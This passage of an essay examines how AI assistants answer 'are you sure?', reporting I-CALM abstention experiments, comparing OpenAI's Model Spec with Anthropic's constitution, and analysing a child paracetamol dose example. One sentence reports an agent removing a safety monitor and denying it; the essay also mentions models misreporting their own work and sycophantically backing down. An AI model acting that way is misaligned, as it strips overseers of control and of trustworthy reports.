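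| | Questions answered | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Likelihood ratio | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no instruction | 97% | 99% | 95% | 1.05 | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini, invited to say "I don't know" | 29% | 47% | 12% | 3.8 | 22% |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56% | 81% | 36% | 2.2 | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, no instruction | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.0 | 44% |
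| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, invited to say "I don't know" | 70% | 84% | 53% | 1.6 | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 71% | 88% | 50% | 1.8 | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B, no instruction | 96% | 99.7% | 95% | 1.05 | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B, invited to say "I don't know" | 0.2% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | too few to tell | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 45% | 81% | 32% | 2.6 | 52% |

Without instructions, the models answered nearly everything, so users learned nothing from the fact that a model had answered. I-CALM made that fact modestly informative. But a well-calibrated model that followed the 70% rule would have been right on more than 70% of the answers it gave. None of the three models reached that level, and Llama was still wrong more than half the time.

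Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM targeted wrong answers 28.7% better than the strongest alternative, asking for a confidence number and keeping only the answers with the highest confidence. That figure averages a 78% improvement for Llama, a 16% improvement for Gemini and an 8% decline for GPT-5 mini.

Removing parts of the method showed what each contributed for GPT-5 mini. Without the payoffs, it answered 76% of questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong. Without the request for a confidence number, it answered only 25%, withholding many right answers along with the wrong ones. Without the principles, it answered 68%, with an error rate of 42%. For Gemini and Llama, adding the principles made the largest difference. Reminding a model of something like a norm of assertion can evidently change which answers it gives, even though the reminder adds no new facts.

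The models didn't adjust to the payoffs as the arithmetic required. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the loss for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100. GPT-5 mini should then have answered only when it was more than 99.4% confident, yet 42.5% of the answers it gave were still wrong, compared with 41.8% before. When they raised the reward for "I don't know" to 40 points, no answer was worth giving, but the model still gave 68% of its right ones. The bigger reward did make it more cautious, and the error rate fell to 28.5%. Telling an assistant that "I don't know" is a perfectly good reply may therefore help more than warning it that a mistake would be disastrous. However, the experiments covered only short factual questions, and the models were deciding whether to answer, not whether to vouch for an answer already given.

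### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. Its first version, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The ranking is broadly consistent with Kalai and colleagues' scoring, but it doesn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Without that, a model can't work out how sure it should be before answering without a hedge.

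OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. When asked whether it is sure, an assistant should therefore be truthful about whether its answer is right, whether it has checked, and where its doubts lie.

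Users can ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want this just because it thinks they would like to hear it. Someone who types "are you sure?" for the third time has not asked for a different answer, or for a "yes". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes guidance that the model should look beyond what a user seems to want at the moment and consider how they might respond to relevant information, but should not privately decide what they "really" want.

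Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be calibrated, which it explains as acknowledging uncertainty when relevant and conveying neither more nor less confidence than Claude has. Its list of good professional habits includes being honest about what one did and didn't do and how confident one is in the conclusions. It also rules out white lies. These requirements apply to sincere assertions, not to performances the user has asked for, such as role-play.

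The two documents differ mainly in form. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as centred on character and virtue. This difference could matter in a case that neither company foresaw, but a model that followed either document would answer an ordinary "are you sure?" in roughly the same way.

Neither text is evidence of how models behave. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents tests of how well they follow it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before the new Spec appeared, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

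### Too much hedging and too little comfort

An assistant that hedges everything is useless, because "I may be wrong" after every answer is as uninformative as a constant "I'm sure". It may also do some harm, because users who see a warning on every right answer learn to skip it. In the extreme case, Llama was simply invited to say "I don't know", and it gave almost no wrong answers but withheld more than 99% of its right ones.

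But this objection applies only to indiscriminate hedging. A selective hedge can identify which part of the answer is in doubt. If an assistant says, "The case exists, but I'm not certain of the year," a lawyer knows what to look up. Admitting doubt also doesn't always make users trust an assistant less. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* cites a study by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which people trusted a model more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty.

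How much caution is too much also depends on the user. The simple invitation gave GPT-5 mini a better likelihood ratio than I-CALM did, but it also led the model to withhold more than half of its right answers. A user about to swallow a tablet might gladly accept that, while one settling a bet would find it infuriating.

The other worry is that refusing to say "yes, I'm sure" to a frightened person can be unkind. A good nurse, for example, doesn't answer every anxious question with a probability.

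An assistant can usually be kind without vouching for anything. Anthropic's constitution gives the example of someone whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude can point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and that the person's grief reflects how much they cared, without claiming that nothing could have been done. Both statements are comforting, and the person can safely believe them.

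Some people want to hear "I'm sure" even when the assistant has no grounds to say it, and they will be disappointed by even a gentle answer that leaves it out. If the false comfort would affect nothing else, the case for withholding it in a single conversation is fairly weak. The case is stronger across many conversations, because an assistant that says "I'm sure" to soothe people makes the phrase uninformative for everyone who wants to know whether an answer is reliable. When a decision depends on the answer, kindness is much harder to separate from accuracy, because a person who is falsely reassured about a lump may cancel their medical appointment.

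### A parent asks about a dose

Suppose a parent asks an assistant how much paracetamol syrup to give a feverish child who weighs 12 kg. The assistant applies a common rule of 15 mg per kilogram, which gives 180 mg. It assumes the syrup contains 120 mg per 5 ml and answers "7.5 ml". The parent thinks this looks like a lot and asks whether the assistant is sure.

The calculation is correct, but the assistant hasn't asked which syrup the parent has. British pharmacies also sell a stronger children's syrup, with 250 mg per 5 ml. If the parent has that one, 7.5 ml contains 375 mg, about twice the intended dose, and repeating it through the day would exceed the recommended maximum.

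The assistant could repeat, "Yes, I'm sure, 7.5 ml is the correct dose." Even an assistant that was excellent at catching its own arithmetic errors would find none here. The assurance seems to cover the amount the parent is about to pour, but the assistant has grounds only for the 180 mg figure. By Lackey's rule, it may state the dose in milligrams but should not vouch for the volume in millilitres.

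The assistant could back down and say, "You're right to question that, and I apologise. Give 5 ml." This reply is worse. With the weaker syrup, the child would get a third less than the rule recommends, and with the stronger one, 250 mg, which is still well above it. The assistant has no new information about the child or the bottle, only a sign that the parent would prefer a smaller number. The parent will probably think that asking led to a correction, and be less likely to check further.

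A number, such as "I'm 95% confident", is more candid, and for some questions it would be enough. Here the parent can't tell whether it refers to the arithmetic, the dosing rule or the strength of the syrup in the bottle. If it reflects only the fact that most parents of small children have the weaker syrup, it is a lottery assertion, based on the odds and not on anything about this parent's bottle. Even taken at face value, 95% leaves a one-in-twenty chance of a double dose, which is reason enough to spend ten seconds reading the label. But the parent may not realize from the number that the label needs checking, and many people will hear "95%" as "yes".

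The assistant could instead say what its answer is based on: "You'll need to check the strength on your bottle before you give any. I worked out 180 mg from your child's weight and assumed a syrup with 120 mg in 5 ml, which makes 7.5 ml. Some syrups are about twice as strong, and 7.5 ml of those would be too much. I haven't looked up the dosing table, so you'll also need to compare my figure with the one on the label and, if they differ, call a pharmacist before giving it."

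Of the four replies, only this one could reveal the mistake. The assistant puts the urgent instruction first because a tired parent may not read to the end. It separates what it worked out from what it assumed, and names the possibility that would make the answer dangerous. It keeps the 180 mg figure without guaranteeing the 7.5 ml. It also sends the parent to a source that doesn't share its assumptions, which provides a check that a second "yes" couldn't. An assistant with web access should also look up the official table before it replies, though it still couldn't see the bottle.

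The reply has drawbacks. It is longer than "yes", and the same treatment would be absurd for a question about the capital of Peru. For someone with obsessive–compulsive disorder who has already read the label six times, another suggestion to check could make the compulsion worse. The reply also includes the assistant's account of what it did, and models sometimes give false accounts of their own work. But the parent can check the strength printed on the bottle without trusting that account.
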